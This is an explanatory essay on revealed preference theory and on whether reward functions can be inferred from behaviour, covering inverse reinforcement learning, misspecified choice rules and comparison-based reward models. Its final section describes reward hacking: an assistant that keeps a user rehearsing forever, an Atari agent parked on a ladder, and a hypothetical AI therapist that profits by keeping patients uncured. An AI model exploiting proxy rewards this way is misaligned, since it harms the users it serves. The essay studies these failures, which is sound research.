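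In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen discussed commitment, which can lead people to choose something they believe is worse for them than an available alternative. Suppose Bonnie wants to go out with her friends but stays at home because she promised to babysit. In everyday speech, we would say that she preferred to go out but kept her promise. Economists would say that she preferred to stay at home because of the promise. As *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains, they use "preference" for a total evaluation, which includes everything that influences a choice apart from beliefs and constraints. We can't infer from Bonnie's preference in this sense that she expected to enjoy the evening, or that staying at home was good for her.

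The guest's choices can also fit a ranking if we describe the options more finely. Taking the medium apple when a larger one is available is polite, and taking it when it is the largest is greedy, so we may treat these as two different options. The previous section used the same method to make sense of the Allais choices, and it has the same weakness here, because it can make any choices consistent. The philosopher Schwarz adds that if the descriptions are fine enough, no option appears in two different choice situations, so an observer has nothing to compare. The chapter cites a principle of John Broome's that would limit how finely we can divide options, by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. But then we must decide which preferences are rational before we can find out what the guest prefers, and Samuelson had hoped to start from choices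 alone.

### A defence of revealed preference

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) accepts that beliefs matter but denies that this makes preferences mental. Thoma argues that an economist needs to know what a person believes to say which options that person was choosing between. Once the economist has described the options correctly, preference can still be a pattern in what the person chooses or would choose.

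Beck places two conditions on these descriptions. They must be consistent with the person's beliefs about the options, provided those beliefs are consistent with each other. They must also include any feature the person perceives that affects their choices, meaning that the person would sometimes choose differently if they believed the feature was absent. Under these conditions, Romeo chose between dying and living without Juliet. His choice reveals that he preferred death to life without her, which seems right, and it reveals nothing about eloping. The presence of a larger apple changes what the polite guest takes, so the second condition requires the descriptions of his options to include it.

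Thoma also argues that this approach lets economists stay out of disputes about how people make decisions, because their theory applies whatever the process turns out to be. She doubts that people usually have the detailed preferences that mentalists would need. Someone who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important meeting probably just likes coffee and wants to keep calm for the meeting, rather than thinking, "I prefer coffee on days without important meetings."

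Beck objects that the second condition still relies on information about the guest's motives, which it was supposed to avoid, because the obvious reason a larger apple changes his choice is that he cares about not taking the largest. This objection seems too quick. We can find out that the larger apple matters by adding and removing it, without any theory of why it matters, just as we can find out what a thermostat responds to. It is harder to see how we could learn from choices alone what a person believes their options are. Thoma can accept other evidence about beliefs, but this gives up the original hope of a science based only on observable choices.

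Beck and others also object that behaviourists cannot explain choices. If preferring falafel is just choosing it, then "she chose falafel because she preferred it" means that she chose falafel because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. On a unificationist view, we explain things by showing that many of them fit a few patterns, and a single ranking can do that for thousands of purchases. This is a reasonable account of why Afriat's construction is useful, but it does not help much when we want to know what would make the customer stop buying falafel.

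### Dispositions and mental states

The philosopher Francesco Guala takes a position between the two sides. He thinks that preferences are dispositions to choose, which depend on beliefs, and that different things can underlie the same disposition. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, so a disposition is more than a record of past behaviour. But it need not be a psychological state either, because a committee can have preferences. Suppose three members rank candidates A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote, the committee prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No member's ranking is cyclic, so we have to look at the voting rule to explain the cycle.

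Dietrich and List argue for mentalism from ordinary scientific practice. Physicists believe in electrons because their best theories require them, even though nobody observes an electron directly. Dietrich and List say we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real too, because the best theories of economic decisions include them. They don't think this requires economists to study neurons, because they define a preference as a state that motivates action and a belief as a state that represents the world. Like other functionalists, they identify mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of.

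The comparison with physics is generous, because experiments show systematic violations of the economic axioms. We therefore have more reason to doubt that people contain anything like a utility function than that matter contains electrons. Dietrich and List allow for idealisation, and a simplified model of a volcano can still represent a real one. But idealisation leaves us unsure which parts of the model to take literally. Ana plausibly has something in her mind that makes her reach for coffee, but it is much less plausible that she has a complete ranking of everything she could drink.

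*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist claims reduce to claims about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. If so, Dietrich and List are closer to Guala than their language suggests. Beck would resist this, because ascribing a utility function to someone rules out some of the mechanisms that could be producing their choices. Suppose we watch the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A function that always ranks coffee first fits everything we have seen, but it is wrong about her, because she would drink tea before a meeting. This is a good reason to look beyond the recorded choices, but not to prefer mental states to dispositions, since a disposition to drink tea before meetings also distinguishes her from someone who always drinks coffee.

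Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the answer depends on what we are using the theory for. To describe people, we should treat utilities as psychologically real. To advise them, we need the reading on which utilities merely represent preferences. There is a good case for both claims. If the traveller's utilities only summarised her preferences, they could not explain them, so a causal explanation needs something more. But if utility is a real quantity in her mind, we have to ask why she should maximise its average rather than, say, accept a lower average for less risk. If it only represents her preferences, the advice is just to keep them consistent, which is what arguments for the axioms are meant to support.

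### A smoker who wants to quit

In all these cases people act on what they want at the time, given what they believe. Suppose instead that a smoker tells her friends on Sunday that she wants to quit, and pays for a course to help her. On Monday she buys a pack of cigarettes. Does she prefer smoking to quitting?

If preference is nothing but choice, then on Monday she prefers smoking. But she also chose to pay for the course, which implies that she prefers not to smoke. Her preferences may have changed overnight, she may have no consistent ranking, or buying cigarettes during a craving may be a different option from buying them when calm. Thoma's conditions seem to favour the last description, because the craving affects what she does. This description usefully predicts that she will buy cigarettes when she has a craving near a shop and look for help when she does not, but it doesn't tell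 us whether she wants to quit. Guala's account has a similar result, in which she has two dispositions triggered by different circumstances.

The argument from belief helps less than we might expect. If the smoker bought the pack because she wrongly thought that nicotine patches don't work, she is like Romeo, and her choice is poor evidence of what she prefers. But if she has no false beliefs, and her preference includes everything that influences her choice except beliefs and constraints, then she preferred the cigarettes when she bought them. Beck points out that on Hausman's account nobody ever chooses against their preferences. So a mentalist who uses "preference" as economists do agrees with the behaviourist that she preferred the cigarettes on Monday.

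To say that the smoker acted against her preference, we need a narrower notion of preference, in which preferences can compete with cravings as Bonnie's wish to go out competes with her promise. Sen's essay offers one way to describe such a conflict, by ranking preference rankings themselves. The smoker may rank cigarettes first on Monday and still think it would be better to have a non-smoker's preferences.

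Dietrich and List would look for more evidence, for example by asking her why she bought the pack or seeing whether she pays to make cigarettes harder to get. This might show that she never meant to quit, or that the craving overwhelmed her. But if a preference is a state that motivates action, then her craving and her resolve to quit are both preferences. Even if we knew everything about both, we could still disagree about which one to call what she wants.

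We need some reason to treat the smoker's resolve as her real preference and the craving as a kind of error, such as that she still endorses the resolve in the middle of a craving. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises economists who treat people's choices as errors when they depart from standard theory. These economists reconstruct what a person would have chosen with correct reasoning, and so treat the person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. This objection doesn't show that the smoker wants to smoke. Even if we have reason to side with her resolve, whether she would be better off not smoking is a further question.

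### What a learned reward function presupposes

Suppose a company fits a reward function to the smoker's purchases, and the function gives cigarettes a high score. If the company only wants to predict how many packs it needs to stock, it can treat the function as an as-if description. It has to assume that she will keep choosing the same way, but it doesn't need to settle whether she has a mental state that corresponds to the score. Either a behaviourist view or Guala's is enough for this.

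Prediction gets harder when her beliefs change. If she buys a "light" brand because she thinks it is safer, she may stop once she learns that it is not, and a function that scores only brands will not predict that. Beck uses a similar example from Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. Anyone who concludes that she likes wasabi will probably be wrong about what she eats next. So a company that wants predictions for new situations has a practical reason to model beliefs separately, even if it doesn't care what its customers really want.

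Now suppose an assistant uses the same function to decide what the smoker wants, and orders cigarettes for her. Its designers are treating her purchases as evidence of her preferences, which the purchases could misrepresent. If preferring something just meant choosing it, she could never buy cigarettes against her preference, so designers who want to allow for mistakes and lapses have to reject that view. They also need assumptions about what she believed and about whether her craving or her resolve should count, and they can't get either by fitting the function more closely to her purchases.

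People who compare chatbot replies can be in Romeo's position too. Suppose a rater wants an accurate answer and picks a reply because she believes a false statement in it. A reward model that scores that reply higher may predict her choices well, but it would be a mistake to conclude that she wanted a false answer.

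## Can a reward function be recovered from what people do?

An assistant that orders cigarettes for a smoker because she keeps buying them is inferring her preferences from her behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats this kind of inference as a mathematical problem. Given a policy, or a record of someone's actions, IRL looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, from a reward function to a policy that earns a high return. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the IRL problem formally in 2000, and researchers have since used IRL to study animals and to teach machines tasks from demonstrations.

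How accurate a recovered reward function needs to be depends on its use. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who only wants a machine to imitate an expert can use any reward function that helps it do so, even if it doesn't capture the expert's real intentions. Someone who wants to know what the expert is trying to achieve needs a reward function that does capture them, which is much harder to get.

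### A perfect chooser with many reward functions

Even if a person always takes the action with the highest expected return, many reward functions fit what they do. A function that gives zero to everything always fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Doubling every reward in a function that fits produces another that fits. We could exclude the zero function by hand, since it explains nothing, but some of the others are harder to rule out.

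For example, a commuter can walk straight from home to the office or stop at a café on the way. The episode ends when she reaches the office, and her discount factor is 0.9. She gets a reward of 3 for going to the café, because she likes the coffee, and 0 for walking from there to the office. She gets a reward of 2 for going straight to the office, because she arrives early. The café route has a return of 3 and the direct route has a return of 2, so she always goes to the café.

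Now choose any function F that gives a number to each state, as long as it is zero where the episode ends. For each move from a state s to a state s′, add this to the reward, where g is the discount factor:

g × F(s′) − F(s)

This is called potential shaping. The table uses F = 2 at home, −10 at the café and 0 at the office.

| | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Home to café | 3 | 3 + 0.9 × (−10) − 2 = −8 |
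| Café to office | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Home to office | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 0 − 2 = 0 |
| Return by the café route | 3 | −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 |
| Return by the direct route | 2 | 0 |

The café route scores 1 higher in both columns. But the original rewards describe someone who likes going to the café, while the shaped rewards describe someone who hates going there and is delighted to leave. We couldn't work out which description is right from any record of her commutes, however long.

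The trick works for any number of states and any F that is zero at the end. Each move adds g times the F of the state it reaches. The next move subtracts that state's F, and its reward is discounted by an extra factor of g, so the two terms cancel. Only −F at the starting state remains, which is why both returns in the table fell by 2. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If F were not zero at the end, another term would be left over, and it could differ from route to route.

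### When the ambiguity matters

We often don't need to know which reward function is the right one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) argue that ambiguity is a problem only if the reward functions that fit the data give different results in the intended use. An assistant that plans the commuter's usual trips can use either column of the table. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when data narrows the candidates but leaves more than one. For several common kinds of data, they work out which reward functions would still fit even if the data were unlimited. Most of these kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment that the data came from.

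Someone who ranks courses of action without mistakes reveals their order but not the size of the gaps between them, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. A commuter who always chose the better option would stop at the café every day, whether stopping was better by 1 or by 100. Mistakes can help reveal the size of the gap. IRL researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, a choice rule that makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its expected return, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for pairs of replies. A commuter who followed this rule would stop at the café on 73% of days if stopping was better by 1, and practically every day if it was better by 100. But we can infer the gap from these percentages only if her mistakes follow the rule exactly.

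The ambiguity matters when circumstances change. Suppose the office is closed for a public holiday, and the commuter can either stay at home, for a reward of 0, or go to the café and stop there. She should go under the original rewards, which give 3 for the café, but stay at home under the shaped rewards, which give −8 for going. An assistant that had learned the shaped rewards would plan her usual commute correctly but give her bad advice on the holiday.

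Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards can depend on which state an action leads to, the data places no constraint on the average reward of any action whose consequences differ in the new environment. This holds whether the people observed choose perfectly or are Boltzmann-rational. It is a problem for IRL because researchers usually infer a reward function, instead of copying behaviour directly, to have something that works in new situations.

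More varied data helps narrow down the reward function. Watching the commuter on a holiday would rule out the shaped rewards in the table, and Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources always reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. With enough variety, an observer who knows that the commuter is rational can learn a great deal about what she wants.

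### Three explanations of one choice

People procrastinate, misjudge probabilities and give in to cravings, so an observer has to work out a person's choice rule as well as their reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether behaviour can reveal both at once. They call the choice rule a planner and treat it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy.

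Suppose that the commuter stops at the café every day. Here are three explanations:

- She likes the café and does what she likes most.
- She dislikes the café and does what she likes least.
- She has no preference and a fixed habit of going to the café.

We can extend each of the three explanations to cover everything else she does, so that all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable choice rule, because we can choose a rule that produces the observed policy whatever the reward function is.

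Varied data doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible state, so more observation would add nothing. Moving the commuter to a new environment doesn't help either, because someone who does the opposite of what she wants on workdays may also do so on holidays.

They conclude that an assistant that makes no assumptions about a person's rationality cannot rule out high regret, where regret is the gap between the return it achieves for the person and the best return it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

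### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest theory that fits the data, does not single out the explanation of a person's behavior that we want. Scientists usually rely on this preference when many theories fit the same data. It seems natural to do so here too, because "she likes coffee" sounds simpler than "she hates coffee and always does the opposite of what she wants".

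They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the commuter does is 1,000 lines long. We can make it a complete explanation of her behaviour by calling the whole program her habit and adding a line that sets every reward to zero. We can instead add a few lines that give a reward of 1 to whatever the program does and 0 to anything else, and say that she always takes the action with the highest reward. Putting a minus sign in front of the rewards, and another in the choice rule, makes her someone who always does what she likes least.

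These explanations are only a few lines longer than the program, and no correct explanation can be much shorter than it. Adding a few lines that apply her choice rule to her reward function gives a program that computes her behaviour. If the rule and the function fitted into 900 lines, a program of little more than 900 lines would reproduce her behaviour, but we said that the shortest had 1,000.

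The explanation we want might be that she likes coffee, overestimates how much time she has, and is a little too fond of routine. If we reverse both the reward function and the choice rule, the new explanation predicts what she does just as well and is only a couple of symbols longer. So we can't even use simplicity to determine whether she likes the things we think she likes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we want is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to include the exact size of each bias. They mention anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this part as a conjecture, and it is less certain than the rest. Even if the shortest program for the commuter's behaviour computes it from her wants and biases, the habit explanation could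 use that whole program and add its one line, so the explanation we want would at best be about as simple.

The argument has a technical gap, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the explanation we want could be one symbol long. The argument therefore needs a "reasonable" language, one in which steps such as reversing a sign are short, and there is no generally accepted definition of "reasonable". This seems a small weakness, because anyone who picked a language to make the right explanation short would already be assuming which explanation is right.

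According to Armstrong and Mindermann, an observer needs a normative assumption that observation can't supply. This is an assumption about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because whether the commuter likes coffee is a fact about her and not a moral question. Their result shows only that her behaviour does not settle this fact on its own.

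### How economists identify mistakes

Economists had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, want to study people's mistakes without giving up the idea that choices reveal preferences. Some economists object that this requires assumptions that no choice could test. Kőszegi and Rabin reply that standard economics requires them too. For example, someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her without giving her a choice. None of her choices could refute this, because it concerns what she wants when she has no choice. Everyone rejects the idea, but they do so by assumption rather than on the evidence of her choices.

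Their own method is to make an assumption that hardly anyone would dispute and see what follows. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times in a row. A gambler can bet on tails, which gives her a 45% chance of $1 if tails comes up, or on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of $1 if heads comes up. Heads is the better bet, with a 27.5% overall chance of the dollar compared with 22.5% for tails, but she bets on tails. If we assume that she wants the dollar equally whichever way the coin lands, she must believe that tails is more likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

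Once we know about the mistake, we can learn more about what she wants. After another six heads, she asks for blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she probably prefers blueberries. If we had assumed that she makes no mistakes, we would have had to say that she enjoys betting on a change of side, and we could not have inferred anything from her choice of berries.

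The coin is an easy case because we know the true probabilities and need only a weak assumption about money. Kőszegi and Rabin also give a much harder one. A pregnant woman plans to give birth without an anaesthetic and predicts that she will stick to the plan, but during labour she asks for one. There are two natural explanations for why her prediction was wrong. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to what is good for her. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along but lacked the self-control, in which case her earlier plan is the better guide. Both explanations fit what she did, but they imply opposite advice for her doctor.

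Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can handle this as they handle other rival theories, by looking for cases where the two predict different behaviour. For instance, if women stop planning to do without an anaesthetic once they have given birth and know the pain, that would favour the first theory. This seems right, but even if the evidence points to a lack of self-control, we can't conclude that the doctor should follow a woman's earlier plan unless we also assume that a wish formed calmly counts for more than one formed in pain. Both theories would describe her behaviour just as accurately without that assumption.

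### Can the assumption be harmless?

If some assumption about how people choose is unavoidable, a weak one might be enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer who wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality will still infer a reward function with the right best policies, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in every situation, takes the best actions most often. For example, if the commuter takes the better route 60% of the time however much better it is, the observer will correctly infer that the café route is better, but will put its advantage at about 0.4 when it is really 1. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly has no such guarantee if that assumption is at all wrong.

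This assumption rules out the strange explanations of the commuter's behaviour. If she did what she liked least, she would take the worse route most often, which contradicts the assumption. If she had no preference, both routes would be best, so under the assumption she would take them equally often. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is therefore not a problem for anyone willing to assume that people mostly do what they like best.

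The assumption fails in the cases where we most need help. When the smoker has a craving and is near a shop, she may buy cigarettes nine times in ten. If she really wants to quit, her most frequent action is not her best one, and an observer who assumes it is will conclude that she wants to smoke. Whether the assumption holds for her depends on what she wants, which is what we were trying to find out.

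Evidence other than choices could help. Kőszegi and Rabin remark that brain activity, smiles and what people say are often easier to observe than choices, and that economists should use them. Above all, we could ask the smoker. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did something similar in a laboratory, paying people to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy and then having them choose between lotteries. People whose choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed could reconsider. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms and revised their choices to fit. It is reasonable to call their original choices mistakes, since they thought so themselves.

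Asking people what they value has its own difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with things as trivial as the order of the questions. When psychologists asked people how to respond rationally to the Allais lotteries, their answers differed, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument. What people say, like what they buy, also depends on what they believe. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's comparisons of an agent's actions depend on how capable they think it is. For example, two people who want the same thing from a journey may disagree about whether a self-driving car should take the short road along a cliff, because only one of them trusts the car.

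When we ask a person what she wants, her answer is also behaviour. If she always did the opposite of what she wanted, she might also say she wanted the opposite. To learn from her answers, we have to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind fairly well. Similarly, a smile is evidence of enjoyment only if we assume that people tend to smile at what they enjoy.

So none of the replies removes the need for an assumption, but they make it look less alarming. People judge each other's wants and lapses all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that we share assumptions we did not learn from observation alone. Few would dispute that people usually mean what they say, and that assumption is enough to establish that the commuter likes coffee. It is not enough when the evidence conflicts, as it does for the smoker. Two observers could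 read the same records correctly and still reach opposite conclusions if they gave different weights to her words and her purchases.

### What a slightly wrong choice rule costs

Even someone who makes sensible assumptions will get the details of a person's choice rule wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the assumed choice rule can lead to large errors in the inferred reward function.

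The commuter's discount factor shows why. Suppose she has the original rewards in the table and a discount factor of 0.9, but an observer wrongly thinks it is 0.7. The observer sees her go to the café and may infer rewards of 8 for going there, −10 for walking from there to the office, and 0 for going straight to the office. These rewards fit her choice if the discount factor is 0.7, because the café route then has a return of 8 − 0.7 × 10 = 1, which is more than 0. At her real discount factor, the return is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1, so an assistant that used the inferred rewards with the right discount factor would send her straight to the office. With rewards of 8,995 and −10,000 instead of 8 and −10, an error of 0.001 in the discount factor would be enough to cause the same mistake.

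Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If an observer is wrong by any amount about the discount factor or about how the environment responds to actions, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be closer than 0.5 to the true one. This holds for all the standard choice rules. Estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely, so the assumed discount factor may be wrong. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can be completely wrong about how noisy the person's choices are and still rank every policy correctly.

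These results concern the worst case. Rewards of 8,995 and −10,000 for a coffee stop are unrealistic because they describe someone whose enormous likes and dislikes cancel almost exactly. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions in advance might solve the problem, but we would have to be sure of not excluding the true one. They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. In their longer 2024 paper, they add that this proof shows a problem only for people who are nearly indifferent about everything, and few people are likely to be.

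Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too find that a tiny error in the choice rule can make the inferred reward badly wrong, but they show this only by constructing a person whose quirks affect exactly the actions that the observer happened to record. They then prove that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the choice rule, given an assumption called log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They give a simple navigation task in which this assumption fails. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and that they measure error by the numerical difference between rewards. Doubling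 every reward makes a large numerical difference but doesn't change behaviour, while reversing the sign of very small rewards makes a small numerical difference but changes behaviour greatly.

Experiments suggest that assuming the wrong choice rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards, first with the correct choice rule and then by assuming Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong rule harmed the inference far more than changing the bias did. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better, although the agent never considered it.

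Hong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate choice rule leads to a more accurate inferred reward. In one test, ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumes they are expert pilots will infer the wrong position for the pad. As the researchers made the assumed choice rule more like the players' real behaviour, the inferred position got steadily closer to the true one. They found the same pattern with simulated biases, and no sign that a small error in the choice rule led to a disastrous error in the reward.

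This is good evidence that better models of human error are useful, but the task was easy. There was only one number to infer, the position of the pad. The researchers also knew that number and could assume the players were trying to land there, so they could see that a more accurate choice rule brought their estimate closer to the truth. Nobody has a true reward function for the smoker to compare with the inferred one. A better choice rule may predict more of her purchases, but so would a sufficiently detailed account of her habits that attributed no preferences to her.

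## Does a reward model trained on comparisons describe what people prefer?

Knox's *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* uses an example to show how much depends on the assumed choice rule. A machine offers people services and reads their answers from their head movements. A woman shakes her head when it offers to take her car for an oil change and nods when it offers to take her child swimming. The machine's choice rule is that people nod at what they want, so it infers that she wants the swimming trip. In Bulgaria, where a nod means no and a shake means yes, the machine would get everyone's wishes backwards. It could still learn to predict Bulgarians' head movements perfectly, because its mistakes about the wishes and about the nods would cancel out.

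Developers usually test a reward model on new comparisons similar to those it was trained on. A good result shows that it predicts which replies raters pick. To describe what people prefer, the model must also stay accurate when circumstances change, and it must score replies highly because of what people liked about them. We have seen that many reward functions can in principle fit the same behaviour. Researchers have since found several specific ways in which reward models predict comparisons well but misdescribe the preferences of the people who made them.

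### Judging outcomes and judging decisions

People who train robots or game-playing agents often compare short clips of behaviour. The Bradley–Terry formula requires a single number for each clip, and developers usually use the sum of the rewards during it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes using regret instead, which is how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

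Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The rewards add up to −2 in both clips, so the summed-reward rule predicts that people will choose between them at random. Almost anyone would pick the first. When actions have certain results, the regret of a clip is

best return from its start − (reward during it + best return from its end)

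The best return from the start is −5. The first clip earns −2 and leaves three steps to go, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second earns −2 and leaves seven steps to go, so its regret is 4. If we replace the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret, the first clip has a 98% chance of being preferred.

The two rules also treat luck differently. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins ends up better off than someone who keeps their money, but buying the ticket was a bad decision. The summed-reward rule ranks the winner's clip higher, while the regret rule ranks the other person's clip higher because it compares the expected results of each action.

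Comparisons can reveal more when people judge decisions rather than outcomes. Knox and colleagues consider a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. An agent should accept if the prize is 11 and decline if it is 9. But someone who ranks outcomes without mistakes puts winning first, declining second and losing last in both cases, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges decisions prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where the agent loses.

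Adding a constant to every reward causes a different problem. If the agent gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, the totals for two clips of equal length rise by the same amount, so the summed-reward rule makes the same predictions. But the best policy is now to avoid the goal forever, because the agent stops gaining points when it gets there. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons always determine the best policies when they are made by regret, but not always when they are made by summed reward.

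To find out which rule people follow, the researchers built a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and roads, roadblocks and coins have small costs or benefits. They taught people these amounts, then asked them to compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They measured each rule's errors with a standard loss, which is 0.69 for guessing and lower for better predictions. The summed-reward rule had a loss of 0.62 and the regret rule 0.57, which means they gave the choices people made a probability of about 54% and 57% on (geometric) average, compared with 50% for guessing. The regret rule describes these people better, although neither rule describes them closely.

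The researchers also used each rule to learn a reward function from the comparisons, then found the best policy for that function. With training sets of about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret rule led to a nearly optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both rules always did, although the regret rule's policies were usually slightly better. So using the wrong choice rule made little difference here once there was plenty of data. But the researchers had collected some of that data specifically to help the summed-reward rule, and without that data, the summed-reward rule led to a policy worse than moving at random.

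Another approach is to get people to choose by the rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same game. In one experiment, with about 40 people per group, the screen showed each clip's summed reward or regret. In another, with ten people per group, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two numbers and choose by it. Both methods moved people's choices significantly towards the intended rule. Rewording the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

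The researchers say they are changing how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. This claim seems fair in a game whose payoffs the researchers set. But if people fit a rule after training, that is no evidence that the rule described them before. And although people who had learned to choose by summed reward followed that rule more closely, the reward functions learned from their choices did comparatively badly.

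The training also has to work for tasks where nobody knows the true rewards, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people on the van game and tested them on a spaceship game with different payoffs. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Even so, untrained people followed the regret rule more closely than people trained in summed reward followed the summed-reward rule.

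For chatbots, the two rules can describe the same training run. People compare single replies, so there is nothing to sum, and developers train the chatbot as if the conversation ended after each reply. Knox points out that this training is odd if the score is a reward for one turn of a longer conversation, because it ignores everything that comes later. It makes more sense if the score measures how close a reply comes to the best available one, because that measure already accounts for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user prefers a clarifying question to an immediate answer. The score and the training are the same on both readings, but on the first she likes being asked questions, and on the second she wants the better answer that the question will lead to.

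### Means scored as ends

People often choose things for what they lead to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an assistant learns from her choices. She would make the same choice whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them and eats them for her health. If she enjoys them, they are a terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them, they are an instrumental goal, and the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

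Confusing means with ends can be disastrous, even if an agent rewarded for the means will at least do what a person would do on the way to the end. Marklund and colleagues show this with a small example. In a concrete version of it, an assistant plans a musician's days. An ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a day of rehearsal is worth −1 because she hates rehearsing, and a concert is worth 100. After each ordinary day there is a 1% chance of an invitation to rehearse. She can follow a rehearsal with a concert or another rehearsal, and after a concert she returns to ordinary days. If the assistant always moves on to the concert, a cycle lasts 102 days on average (100 ordinary days, one rehearsal and one concert) and is worth 99, or about 0.97 a day.

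Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives a rehearsal a score of 5, because raters favoured clips of musicians rehearsing. Going on to the concert earns 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while rehearsing every day earns 5 a day. An assistant that maximises the learned reward will keep the musician rehearsing forever, which is worth −1 a day to her, the worst possible average. Any rehearsal score above 0.99 has the same effect, even though a concert scores about a hundred times that.

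The error in a learned score could be much larger than this. Suppose raters compare single steps and judge each by the reward they see plus the future reward they expect, while developers assume the raters count only the reward they see. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward for each state equals the state's value (the return still to come) plus a constant. If ordinary days score 0 in the musician's case, the learned function would score a rehearsal at 97 and a concert at 99. It would predict the raters' choices perfectly but imply that she likes rehearsals almost as much as concerts.

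The example depends on the musician being unable to have concerts often but able to repeat rehearsals as often as the assistant chooses. Marklund and colleagues think many real situations are similar, but they have proved the result only for this example, and they accept that their definition of the error is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly. They point to a 2018 study of Atari games, in which an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward function rewarded progress towards the key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. If the therapist earns a reward for each short success, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most reward by never moving patients beyond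 short successes.

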